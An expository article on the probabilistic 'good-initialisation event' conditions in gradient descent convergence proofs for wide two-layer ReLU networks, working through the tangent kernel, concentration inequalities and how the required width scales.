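# Good-initialisation events in gradient descent analyses of wide networks: what random initial weights must satisfy and how often they do

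## Random starting weights and the shape of the proofs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network on examples with known answers. At each step, it measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In practice, the weights start as random numbers.

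Large networks can reach zero training error from random starting weights, even when experimenters replace the true labels with random ones. Classical optimisation theory does not guarantee this, because the error is a non-convex function of the weights and so may have poor local minima and flat regions. Since 2018 theorists have proved results that partly explain it for wide networks, those with many neurons in each layer. They typically prove that if the network is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random starting weights, gradient descent brings the training error to zero.

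A training proof whose result holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$" relies on the random starting weights meeting a list of conditions. The set of starting weights that meet all of them is the *good-initialisation event*, or *good event*. The *failure probability* $\delta$ is an upper bound on the chance that the random weights fall outside this set.

### The network and its training

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved an early theorem of this kind for a network that fits on one line. The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and $m$ is its *width*. Neuron $r$ has a weight vector $w_r$ and an output weight $a_r$, and the output is

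$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input, and this state is called its *gate*. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the output at a moderate size however wide the network is, because a sum of $m$ independent terms with random signs typically has size $\sqrt m$.

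The training set holds $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Write $u_i$ for the network's output on $x_i$, and $u$ and $y$ for the vectors of all outputs and all labels. The vector of differences $y-u$ is the *residual*, and the squared loss is half its squared length:

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-y_i)^2 .$$

At each step, gradient descent replaces the weights $W$ with $W-\eta\,\partial L/\partial W$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. *Gradient flow* is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation $dW/dt=-\partial L/\partial W$. Proofs often treat gradient flow first, because the calculus is simpler, and then bound the error from finite steps.

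In the main theorem of Du and colleagues, gradient descent trains only the vectors $w_r$ and leaves the output weights $a_r$ at their starting values. The training problem is still non-convex because the output depends on the $w_r$ through the ReLU. Initially, the coordinates of each $w_r$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $a_r$ is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

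### Where the chance lies

"Full-batch" training uses all $n$ examples at every step. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out what follows for proofs: once the data and the starting weights are fixed, the whole path of training is fixed too. Luck enters only in the draw. A proof can then fall into two halves. Its deterministic half shows that training succeeds from *every* starting point in some set $G$. Its probabilistic half shows that

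$$P\big(W(0)\in G\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Together they give the theorem, and $G$ is the good event.

The proof does not cover starting weights outside $G$, but they may still train well. So $\delta$ bounds the chance of missing the conditions, and the chance that training fails can be far smaller. Experiments in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) give some evidence that it is. Razborov trained two-layer networks on synthetic 100-dimensional data, using widths from 100 to 1,000 and between 100 and 1,000 examples, with ten runs per setting. All of the runs converged, though the largest settings needed a smaller step size. Some runs had ten times as many examples as neurons, whereas Razborov's theorem needs the width to exceed the number of examples by a growing factor.

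The proofs keep the probabilistic and deterministic halves apart because the neurons are independent only at time zero, when the standard inequalities of probability apply to them. Once training starts, every neuron moves in response to the same residual, which depends on all the neurons, so $W(t)$ can't be treated as a fresh random draw. Razborov warns more generally that "quantifiers and randomization do not get along well in one argument". The proofs avoid this problem by establishing, at time zero, a statement about *everything near* the starting point. Du and colleagues, for example, compute the chance that some weight vector within distance $R$ of $w_r(0)$ would flip a gate, rather than the chance that the gate flips during training. Whether such a vector exists depends only on $w_r(0)$ and the input. They then have to show, without using probability, that training never moves a weight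 vector further than $R$ from its starting point.

The literature has not settled on a name for this device. Razborov calls it "quasi-randomness", a term from combinatorics for a list of deterministic properties that random objects have with overwhelming probability, and adds that others write of "assumptions" or "meta-theorems". Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, use "good run", and Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, use "good event". Razborov also suggests that such lists could help to identify how real data and real starting weights differ from synthetic random ones.

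Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the list of events must also cover the randomness of the batches. The appendix of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) groups its events by the source of randomness. One event covers the starting weights of a single neuron, and another covers those of all the neurons. Further events cover each batch, all the batches together, and a fresh test point. Full-batch training does not need the batch events.

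### The tangent kernel and the residual equation

The deterministic half of the proof has to include a reason why training succeeds. For squared loss, proofs usually track the outputs instead of the weights, because a wide network can fit the data with many different sets of weights, whereas each output $u_i$ has a single target, $y_i$.

Under gradient flow the chain rule gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_{ij}(t)\,(y_j-u_j),\qquad H_{ij}=\Big\langle \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial W},\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial W}\Big\rangle .$$

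The matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per training input, is the *Jacobian*. The $n$-by-$n$ matrix $H$ of inner products between its rows is the *tangent kernel*. Its entry $H_{ij}$ measures how strongly an error on example $j$ pushes the output on example $i$. For the ReLU network above it has a simple form: $H_{ij}$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the share of neurons that are on for both inputs. In vector notation the equation reads

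$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u).$$

Now differentiate the squared length of the residual. Any matrix of inner products satisfies $v^{\top}Hv\ge\lambda_{\min}(H)\,\|v\|^2$ for every vector $v$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2=-2\,(y-u)^{\top}H(t)\,(y-u)\ \le\ -2\,\lambda_{\min}(H(t))\,\|y-u\|^2 .$$

If $\lambda_{\min}(H(t))$ stays above some positive number $\lambda$ throughout training, this inequality forces

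$$\|y-u(t)\|^2\ \le\ e^{-2\lambda t}\,\|y-u(0)\|^2 .$$

The residual shrinks exponentially, so training converges to a perfect fit. With $\lambda=0.1$, the residual's length at least halves every seven units of time. If $\lambda_{\min}$ were zero, training at that moment would do nothing to correct some combination of errors. Lecture notes by Du and Rangarajan (2022), *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, give the same derivation for a loss averaged over the examples, which only divides the rate by $n$.

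Where could a positive lower bound come from? As the width grows, the share of neurons that are on for both inputs approaches a probability, and the kernel at the start approaches a fixed matrix $H^{\infty}$, the *limiting kernel*. For inputs of length 1 its entries are

$$H^{\infty}_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)}{2\pi}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $H^{\infty}$, $\lambda_0$, depends on the training inputs and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the particular weights drawn. For two inputs at right angles, $H^{\infty}$ has $1/2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\lambda_0=1/2$. If the inputs point in similar directions, with inner product 0.9, $\lambda_0$ drops to about 0.11. For two identical inputs it is zero, which is consistent with the fact that no network can give the same input two different labels. Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$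 whenever no two training inputs are parallel.

In a proof of this type, the data make $\lambda_0$ positive, and the random starting weights must meet two conditions. $H(0)$ must be close to $H^{\infty}$, and small movements of the weights must leave the kernel nearly unchanged. Du and colleagues use these conditions to keep $\lambda_{\min}(H(t))$ above $\lambda_0/2$, so the squared residual decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$.

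The deterministic half can also be proved without the kernel argument. Frei and colleagues study "benign overfitting", in which a classifier fits even the wrong labels in its training data and still predicts new examples well. In their setting, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the first training step can move the weights a long way relative to their initial size. This is the opposite of lazy training, in which the weights barely move. Their proof still has the same two halves. They first define a good run and bound its probability, then reason deterministically about any such run.

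### Conditions on the weights, on the data, and on both

Some conditions concern the starting weights alone. Park and colleagues require every starting vector $w_r(0)$ to have length at least $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The squared length is a sum of $d$ squared Gaussians and has mean $d$. It falls below half its mean with probability at most $e^{-d/16}$, so the probability that at least one of the $m$ neurons violates the condition is at most $m\,e^{-d/16}$. With 1,000 neurons, this bound is below 0.01 when $d$ is at least 185. Extra width makes the condition harder to meet because more starting vectors have to be long enough.

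Other conditions concern the data alone. A common one is that different inputs should be nearly at right angles; Frei and colleagues also need the number of wrong labels to be not far above its expected value. If a theorem treats the data as fixed, as in Du and colleagues' work, such a condition is an assumption (for example, that no two inputs are parallel) and the good event is a set of weights. The good event covers both weights and data when the data are random too. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023), each element of the event is a triple of output weights, first-layer weights and training inputs.

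The conditions that tie weights and data together tend to be the most delicate. Xu and Gu need every training input to switch on a fixed fraction of the neurons whose output weight has the same sign as that input's label. They need this because a ReLU neuron that is off for every training input has zero gradient, so its weights never change again, and training can stall if too many neurons are in this state. Frei and colleagues have no such condition, because their activation function slopes upwards everywhere and no neuron is ever fully off. Their only conditions on the weights are two upper bounds on the size of the weight matrix, which fail with probability at most $\delta$. The data conditions also fail with probability at most $\delta$, so a good run has probability at least $1-2\delta$.

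Razborov's longer list has twelve properties: three of the data, three of the starting weights, four of both together, and two of the tangent kernel at the start. None of them involves the labels. In his theorem, an adversary may choose almost any labels after seeing the data and the starting weights, provided the labels are not too large.

Sometimes a careful choice of the starting distribution makes a condition unnecessary. Park and colleagues draw half of the neurons at random, then copy each one with the opposite output sign. The two halves cancel, so the network initially outputs exactly zero on every input, and they don't need the bound on the size of the starting outputs that other proofs require.

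### Four tools for the probability bound

Four inequalities do much of the work in the probabilistic half. The simplest is the *union bound*: for any events $A_1,\dots,A_k$,

$$P(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_k)\ \le\ P(A_1)+\dots+P(A_k).$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the conditions' individual failure probabilities. The bound holds even when the conditions are not independent, which matters because conditions on the same random weights rarely are.

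*Markov's inequality* applies to any quantity $Z$ that is never negative. For every $t>0$,

$$P(Z\ge t)\ \le\ \frac{E[Z]}{t},$$

where $E[Z]$ is the mean. *Hoeffding's inequality* is about averages. If $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, their average $\bar Z$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\bar Z-E[\bar Z]|\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is *concentration*: the average of many independent terms lies near its mean, and the chance of an exception falls exponentially with their number.

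*Gaussian anti-concentration* works in the other direction and limits how often a random number lands very close to a given value. For a standard Gaussian $z$,

$$P(|z|<R)\ \le\ \frac{2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\ \approx\ 0.8\,R,$$

since the bell curve is nowhere higher than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the interval from $-R$ to $R$ has length $2R$. Proofs about ReLU networks need this to control the gates. If $x$ has length 1, then $w_r(0)\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian, and moving $w_r$ by less than $R$ changes it by less than $R$. The gate can flip only if $w_r(0)\cdot x$ started within $R$ of zero.

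With $R=0.01$ and 1,000 neurons, each gate is at risk with probability at most 0.008, so on average at most 8 gates are at risk for a given input. A bound that holds with high probability requires one of the other tools, and the choice matters. At a failure probability of 0.01, Markov's inequality shows only that fewer than 798 gates are at risk, which is almost no information. Hoeffding's inequality lowers the bound to 59.

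These proofs still use Markov's inequality because it requires only the mean of a nonnegative quantity, so it applies to sums of dependent terms and to quantities with no upper limit. Du and colleagues use it to bound the squared length of the starting residual. The mean is of order $n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the value is at most of order $n/\delta$. They say they chose the simplest inequalities to get the cleanest proof. As a result, their required width grows as $1/\delta^3$, where sharper tools would often leave only a logarithm of $1/\delta$.

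Markov's inequality can also give exponentially small bounds when it is applied to an exponential of the quantity of interest, which is a standard technique. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it to bound the chance of a bad start. Training can go wrong if some neuron initially points too far away from the "teacher", a fixed direction used to generate the labels. In high dimensions a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this is unlikely, and the technique bounds its probability at $(5/4)^{-(d-1)/2}$ per neuron, where $d$ is the input dimension. A union bound then multiplies this by the number of neurons, $m$. For a total failure probability of 0.01, the paper's conditions require at least 48 neurons and, at that width, at least 90 input dimensions.

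The width needed for a useful bound depends on the required accuracy and the number of inputs. Suppose a proof requires the share of neurons that are on for each training input to lie within 0.05 of one half. For one input, each neuron is on with probability $1/2$ by symmetry, independently of the others, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $\varepsilon=0.05$. At $m=1{,}000$, the failure probability is at most $2e^{-5}$, or about 0.0135. This is small enough for one input, but the union bound over 100 inputs gives 1.35, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. At $m=2{,}000$, the bound falls to $2e^{-10}$, or about 0.00009, for one input and to about 0.009 for all 100.

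The bound is uninformative at 1,000 neurons partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. The exact binomial probability of a miss on one input is about 0.0014, a tenth of Hoeffding's figure, so a union bound over 100 inputs would give 0.14. The width obtained from such a proof is enough for the argument to hold, but a narrower network may well satisfy the same condition.

In general the condition holds for all $n$ inputs, with failure probability at most $\delta$, as soon as

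$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here the required width grows slowly with the number of inputs. At $\delta=0.01$, going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raises it from 1,981 to 2,902. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the width. The tangent kernel has $n^2$ entries whose errors can add up, so a proof that needs the whole matrix to be accurate must use a smaller $\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows, and the required width then rises as a power of $n$.

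## Two-layer ReLU regression: the three conditions of Du and co-authors

The theorem of Du and colleagues concerns the two-layer ReLU network introduced above. The inputs have length 1, and no label exceeds a fixed constant in size. Suppose that $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, is positive and that the width satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ K\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3},$$

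where the constant $K$ depends only on the bound on the labels. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, gradient flow satisfies

$$\|y-u(t)\|^2\ \le\ e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|y-u(0)\|^2\qquad\text{for all }t\ge 0 .$$

This width does not depend on the target training error. Du and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Li and Liang, in which the width must grow as the target error shrinks, so it does not guarantee that any finite network reaches zero error. The width in Du and colleagues' theorem depends on the labels only through their size, so the theorem covers random labels as well as true ones.

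The good event consists of three conditions. Two of them use the *operator norm* $\|E\|$ of a matrix $E$, which is the largest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector. Adding a symmetric matrix $E$ to another symmetric matrix lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most $\|E\|$. With $H(W)$ for the tangent kernel at weights $W$, the conditions are:

- **Kernel condition:** $\|H(0)-H^\infty\|\le\lambda_0/4$.
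- **Gate condition:** $\|H(W)-H(0)\|\le\lambda_0/4$ for every $W$ in which each neuron's vector lies within a distance $R$ of its starting value.
- **Residual condition:** $\|y-u(0)\|^2$ is at most a constant times $n/\delta$.

The kernel and gate conditions together keep the smallest eigenvalue at or above $\lambda_0/2$ as long as no neuron has moved further than $R$. The residual condition then limits how far the neurons can move.

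### The limiting kernel and why its smallest eigenvalue is positive

The entry $H_{ij}(0)$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the share of neurons that are on for both inputs, so its mean is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the probability that a neuron with Gaussian weight vector $w$ is on for both.

A little geometry gives this probability. Project $w$ onto the plane that contains $x_i$ and $x_j$. The projection is equally likely to point in any direction round the circle. The neuron is on for $x_i$ if the projection points within 90 degrees of $x_i$, which is half of the circle, and the same holds for $x_j$. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of $\pi-\theta$ radians out of $2\pi$. Hence

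$$H^\infty_{ij}=\cos\theta\;\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

which is the formula of the previous section written in terms of the angle. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give it in closed form and build on it to study how fast different labels train.

Take two inputs at 60 degrees. Then $\cos\theta=1/2$ and $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi=1/3$, so

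$$H^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6\\1/6&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $2/3$, for the direction $(1,1)$, and $1/3$, for the direction $(1,-1)$, so $\lambda_0=1/3$. If the kernel stayed at $H^\infty$, the mean of the two examples' errors would shrink as $e^{-2t/3}$ and their difference as $e^{-t/3}$. A network that starts with zero output would therefore take twice as long to fit opposite labels as equal ones.

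The theorem's rate depends only on $\lambda_0$, so it describes the slowest case. Arora and colleagues prove the more detailed statement for any number of inputs, provided the starting weights are small and the network is even wider. They also computed the eigenvectors for two classes of images from the MNIST and CIFAR data sets. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why experimenters see slower training with random labels.

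Why is $\lambda_0$ positive when no two inputs are parallel? For any vector $v$ of $n$ numbers,

$$v^\top H^\infty v=E\,\|g(w)\|^2,\qquad g(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i\ge 0\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the left side is zero, then $g(w)=0$ for almost every $w$. Du and colleagues show that this forces every $v_i$ to be zero.

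The $i$-th term of $g$ jumps between $0$ and $v_ix_i$ as $w$ crosses the hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$. No other input is parallel to $x_i$, so every other term jumps on a different hyperplane. Those hyperplanes meet the first one only in sets of lower dimension, which can't cover it, so some point lies on the hyperplane of $x_i$ and on no other. Near that point only the $i$-th term changes. Since $g$ is zero on both sides, the jump $v_ix_i$ must be zero, and so $v_i=0$. The same argument works for each input, so $v=0$. Therefore $v^\top H^\infty v>0$ for every nonzero $v$, which means $\lambda_0>0$.

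The assumption is slightly stronger than necessary. It excludes opposite inputs because they count as parallel, yet a training set of two opposite inputs has $\lambda_0=1/2$, since no neuron is on for both. More seriously, *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal, 2019) points out that the argument gives no lower bound on the size of $\lambda_0$. For two inputs one degree apart, the formula gives $\lambda_0\approx0.0029$. Since the width required by the theorem has a factor of $1/\lambda_0^4$, reducing the angle between two inputs from 60 degrees to one degree multiplies that factor by about 190 million.

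### The kernel condition: Hoeffding and a union bound

Fix a pair of inputs. $H_{ij}(0)$ is an average of $m$ independent terms, one per neuron. Each term is either $0$ or $x_i\cdot x_j$, so all of them lie in an interval of length at most 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|H_{ij}(0)-H^\infty_{ij}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The condition concerns the whole matrix. The operator norm is never larger than the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each of the $n^2$ entries is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the Frobenius norm of the error is at most $n\varepsilon$. It is therefore enough to take $\varepsilon=\lambda_0/(4n)$. A union bound over the entries then shows that the kernel condition fails with probability at most

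$$2n^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m\lambda_0^2}{8n^2}\Big),$$

and this is at most $\delta$ as soon as

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8n^2}{\lambda_0^2}\,\ln\frac{2n^2}{\delta}.$$

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, $8n^2/\lambda_0^2=288$. At a failure probability of 1%, the logarithm is $\ln 800\approx6.68$, so the kernel condition needs about 1,930 neurons.

The exact figure depends on how the bound is calculated. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use the same step but let each term range from $-1$ to $1$, which quadruples the required width to about 7,700. A normal approximation suggests that roughly 400 neurons would be enough here. With any of these figures, the kernel condition requires far less width than the rest of the theorem.

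### The gate condition: anti-concentration and Markov

The kernel condition does not guarantee anything about later times, because training moves the neurons and can flip their gates. A neuron's contribution to $H_{ij}$ changes only if its gate for $x_i$ or $x_j$ flips.

We say the gate of neuron $r$ on input $x_i$ is *at risk* if replacing $w_r(0)$ with some vector within distance $R$ of it would flip the gate. This requires $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ to lie within $R$ of zero, which has probability at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$ by Gaussian anti-concentration.

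Let $N_i$ be the number of neurons whose gate on $x_i$ is at risk, and let $N=N_1+\dots+N_n$. If every neuron stays within $R$ of its start, then

$$|H_{ij}(W)-H_{ij}(0)|\ \le\ \frac{N_i+N_j}{m}.$$

The sum of the absolute values of all the entries is an upper bound on the operator norm. Adding the last inequality over all $n^2$ pairs gives

$$\|H(W)-H(0)\|\ \le\ \frac{2nN}{m}.$$

There are $mn$ gates in all, so the mean of $N$ is at most $2mnR/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Markov's inequality turns this into a statement that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

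$$\|H(W)-H(0)\|\ \le\ \frac{4n^2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta}.$$

The right side equals $\lambda_0/4$ when

$$R=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{16}\cdot\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2}\ \approx\ 0.157\,\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2}.$$

This distance is very short compared with the length of a starting vector, which is around $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. In the 60-degree example with $\delta=0.01$, it is about 0.00013. The condition also allows very few gates to be at risk. To keep $2nN/m$ below $\lambda_0/4$, the share of all gates at risk must be at most $\lambda_0/(8n^2)$. That is about 1% in the two-input example. With 1,000 inputs, it is at most one gate in 16 million, since $\lambda_0$ never exceeds $1/2$.

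The proof depends on the bound $2nN/m$ not containing $W$, because training produces displacements that depend on the starting weights. It would not be enough to fix a displacement for every neuron in advance and show that, with probability $1-\delta$, few gates flip. Each choice of displacements would have its own set of bad starting weights, of probability at most $\delta$, and training could produce a choice that is bad for the weights it started from. A simple union bound would not rule this out, because there are infinitely many possible choices.

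The count $N$ depends only on the starting weights, so if $N$ is small, the kernel stays stable under every displacement of length at most $R$, including the one that training produces. Du and colleagues write the expected change in the kernel as if $W$ were fixed, but they bound it using the at-risk gates, so the argument covers all nearby $W$ at once.

Covering all the displacements, rather than one fixed in advance, only roughly doubles the probability. A fixed displacement that raises $w_r\cdot x_i$ by $R$ flips the gate only if $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ was at most $R$ below zero, while the at-risk count includes starting values on both sides of zero.

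### The residual condition: Markov again

The starting output on $x_i$ is a sum of $m$ terms with independent random signs $a_r$, divided by $\sqrt m$. Its mean is zero, and the signs make the cross terms vanish when one squares the sum and takes the mean. Only the average of $E[\sigma(w_r\cdot x_i)^2]$ over the neurons remains. As $w_r\cdot x_i$ is a standard Gaussian and the ReLU removes its negative half, this average is $1/2$. Therefore

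$$E\,\|y-u(0)\|^2=\|y\|^2+\frac n2,$$

and by Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|y-u(0)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{\|y\|^2+n/2}{\delta}.$$

Bounded labels make the numerator of order $n$. Du and colleagues give the mean squared output as 1. The correct value is $1/2$, which changes only the constant. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the correct value and gives explicit constants for the same network under a different training method.

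For two inputs with labels of size 1, the squared residual has mean 3, so Markov's inequality at $\delta=0.01$ bounds it by 300. In a wide network the starting outputs are nearly Gaussian, and when the inputs are 60 degrees apart, the 99th percentile of the squared residual is below 15, so the bound is at least 20 times larger than it needs to be.

Pairing neurons with opposite output signs removes this condition, because it makes the starting residual exactly $y$. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2022) do this in *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks*, as do Park and colleagues. But the starting kernel then averages only $m/2$ independent terms, so the Hoeffding step needs twice the width, which in the example is about 3,850 neurons instead of 1,930.

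### How the loop closes

The rest of the proof is deterministic, but it looks circular. The kernel stays near its initial value only if the weights stay near theirs. The weights do so only if the residual shrinks quickly, and the proof that it shrinks quickly relies on the kernel staying near its initial value.

Start by assuming the conclusion about the kernel: suppose that $\lambda_{\min}(H(s))\ge\lambda_0/2$ at all times $s$ up to $t$. By the residual equation, the *squared* length of the residual decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 s}$, so its length satisfies

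$$\|y-u(s)\|\ \le\ e^{-\lambda_0 s/2}\,\|y-u(0)\|.$$

Now consider the speed of a single neuron. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dw_r}{ds}=\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-u_i)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_r\cdot x_i\ge0\}.$$

Each $x_i$ has length 1, so the speed is at most $1/\sqrt m$ times the sum of the absolute errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt n$ times the length of the residual:

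$$\Big\|\frac{dw_r}{ds}\Big\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac nm}\;\|y-u(s)\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac nm}\;e^{-\lambda_0s/2}\,\|y-u(0)\|.$$

The integral of $e^{-\lambda_0s/2}$ over all time is $2/\lambda_0$. So, however long training lasts, no neuron travels further than

$$R'=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

The published version of $R'$ lacks the factor 2 because it applies the decay rate of the squared length to the length itself. This omission also affects only constants.

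The permitted distance $R$ does not depend on the width, while $R'$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so a sufficiently wide network has $R'<R$. Wide networks can fit the data with such small movements because the effects add up across neurons. Each of the $m$ neurons moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$ and enters the output with a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so together they can change the output by an amount that does not shrink with the width.

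To turn the assumption into a conclusion, suppose that some neuron does at some point reach distance $R$ from its start, and let $t_0$ be the first time this happens. Up to $t_0$ every neuron is within $R$. The kernel and gate conditions then give

$$\lambda_{\min}(H(s))\ \ge\ \lambda_0-\frac{\lambda_0}4-\frac{\lambda_0}4=\frac{\lambda_0}2$$

for all $s$ up to $t_0$. But in that case the bound on movement applies, and no neuron has travelled further than $R'$, which is less than $R$. This contradicts the choice of $t_0$. So no neuron ever reaches distance $R$, the smallest eigenvalue stays at $\lambda_0/2$ or above for ever, and the residual decays as the theorem states.

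This is a *first-exit argument*. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) had to spell it out in full to verify a version of the theorem with the proof checker Lean. The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on movement, and the final one derives it. Zhu also had to prove that gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually assume.

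Zhu's theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh but not the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for the ReLU, their differential equation should strictly be a differential inclusion, a generalisation that allows several possible velocities at one point. Their theorem for finite steps does not have this difficulty.

The verified theorem also needs a much larger width to close the loop than to control the starting kernel. With 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, Zhu's condition on the starting kernel requires a width of around $2\times10^8$, while the condition that closes the loop requires at least $2.5\times10^{15}$.

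### Where each factor of the width comes from

In the ReLU theorem, the requirement $R'<R$ reads

$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}\ <\ \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{16}\cdot\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2}.$$

Solving for the width gives

$$m\ >\ \frac{512}{\pi}\cdot\frac{n^5\,\|y-u(0)\|^2}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^2},$$

and the residual condition replaces $\|y-u(0)\|^2$ by a quantity of order $n/\delta$. The result is $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. Every factor in $R'$ or $1/R$ enters the width squared, because the neurons' movement shrinks only as the square root of the width.

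| Step in the proof | What it contributes to $R'/R$ | What it contributes to the width |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the $n^2$ kernel entries | $n^2$ | $n^4$ |
| Markov's inequality for the at-risk gates | $1/\delta$ | $1/\delta^2$ |
| Kernel may change by only $\lambda_0/4$ | $1/\lambda_0$ | $1/\lambda_0^2$ |
| Neurons keep moving for a time of order $1/\lambda_0$ | $1/\lambda_0$ | $1/\lambda_0^2$ |
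| All $n$ errors push on each neuron | $\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
| Markov's inequality for the starting residual | $\sqrt{n/\delta}$ | $n/\delta$ |

A small $\lambda_0$ leaves less room for the kernel to change. It also slows training, which gives the neurons more time to drift.

Apart from the logarithm in the kernel condition, the failure probability $\delta$ enters only through Markov's inequality. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of ten shrinks the permitted distance $R$ tenfold, which multiplies the required width by 100. It also raises the bound on the squared residual tenfold, which multiplies the required width by another 10. The theorem therefore requires a network a thousand times as wide to go from 99% to 99.9% confidence.

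The two-input example shows the size of these numbers. Give each of the three conditions a third of the total failure probability, so that a union bound yields $\delta$ overall. The width requirement becomes

$$m\ >\ 4{,}400\;\frac{n^5\,(\|y\|^2+n/2)}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}.$$

For two inputs 60 degrees apart, labels of size 1 and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 34 trillion neurons. The kernel condition, at its share of the failure probability, requires about 2,240 neurons. The two uses of Markov's inequality contribute a factor of $(3/\delta)^3$, or 27 million, to the 34 trillion.

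Song and Yang keep the structure of the proof but replace Markov's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the independence of the neurons. Their proof needs a width of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, up to logarithmic factors, and $\delta$ appears only in those factors.

Arora and colleagues also restate the theorem for starting vectors whose coordinates have standard deviation $\kappa\le1$ instead of 1, which increases the required width by a factor of $1/\kappa^2$. Since $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ now has standard deviation $\kappa$, it lies within $R$ of zero more often, by a factor of up to $1/\kappa$. To compensate, the permitted distance has to shrink by a factor of $\kappa$, and the required width grows as the inverse square of that distance. With starting weights a tenth of the usual size, the theorem requires a network a hundred times as wide, although smaller weights also make the starting outputs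 smaller.

### Finite steps, and training both layers

Real gradient descent takes steps of a finite size $\eta$. Du and colleagues show that a width of the same order is enough if $\eta$ is at most of order $\lambda_0/n^2$. After $k$ steps,

$$\|y-u(k)\|^2\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}2\Big)^k\|y-u(0)\|^2 .$$

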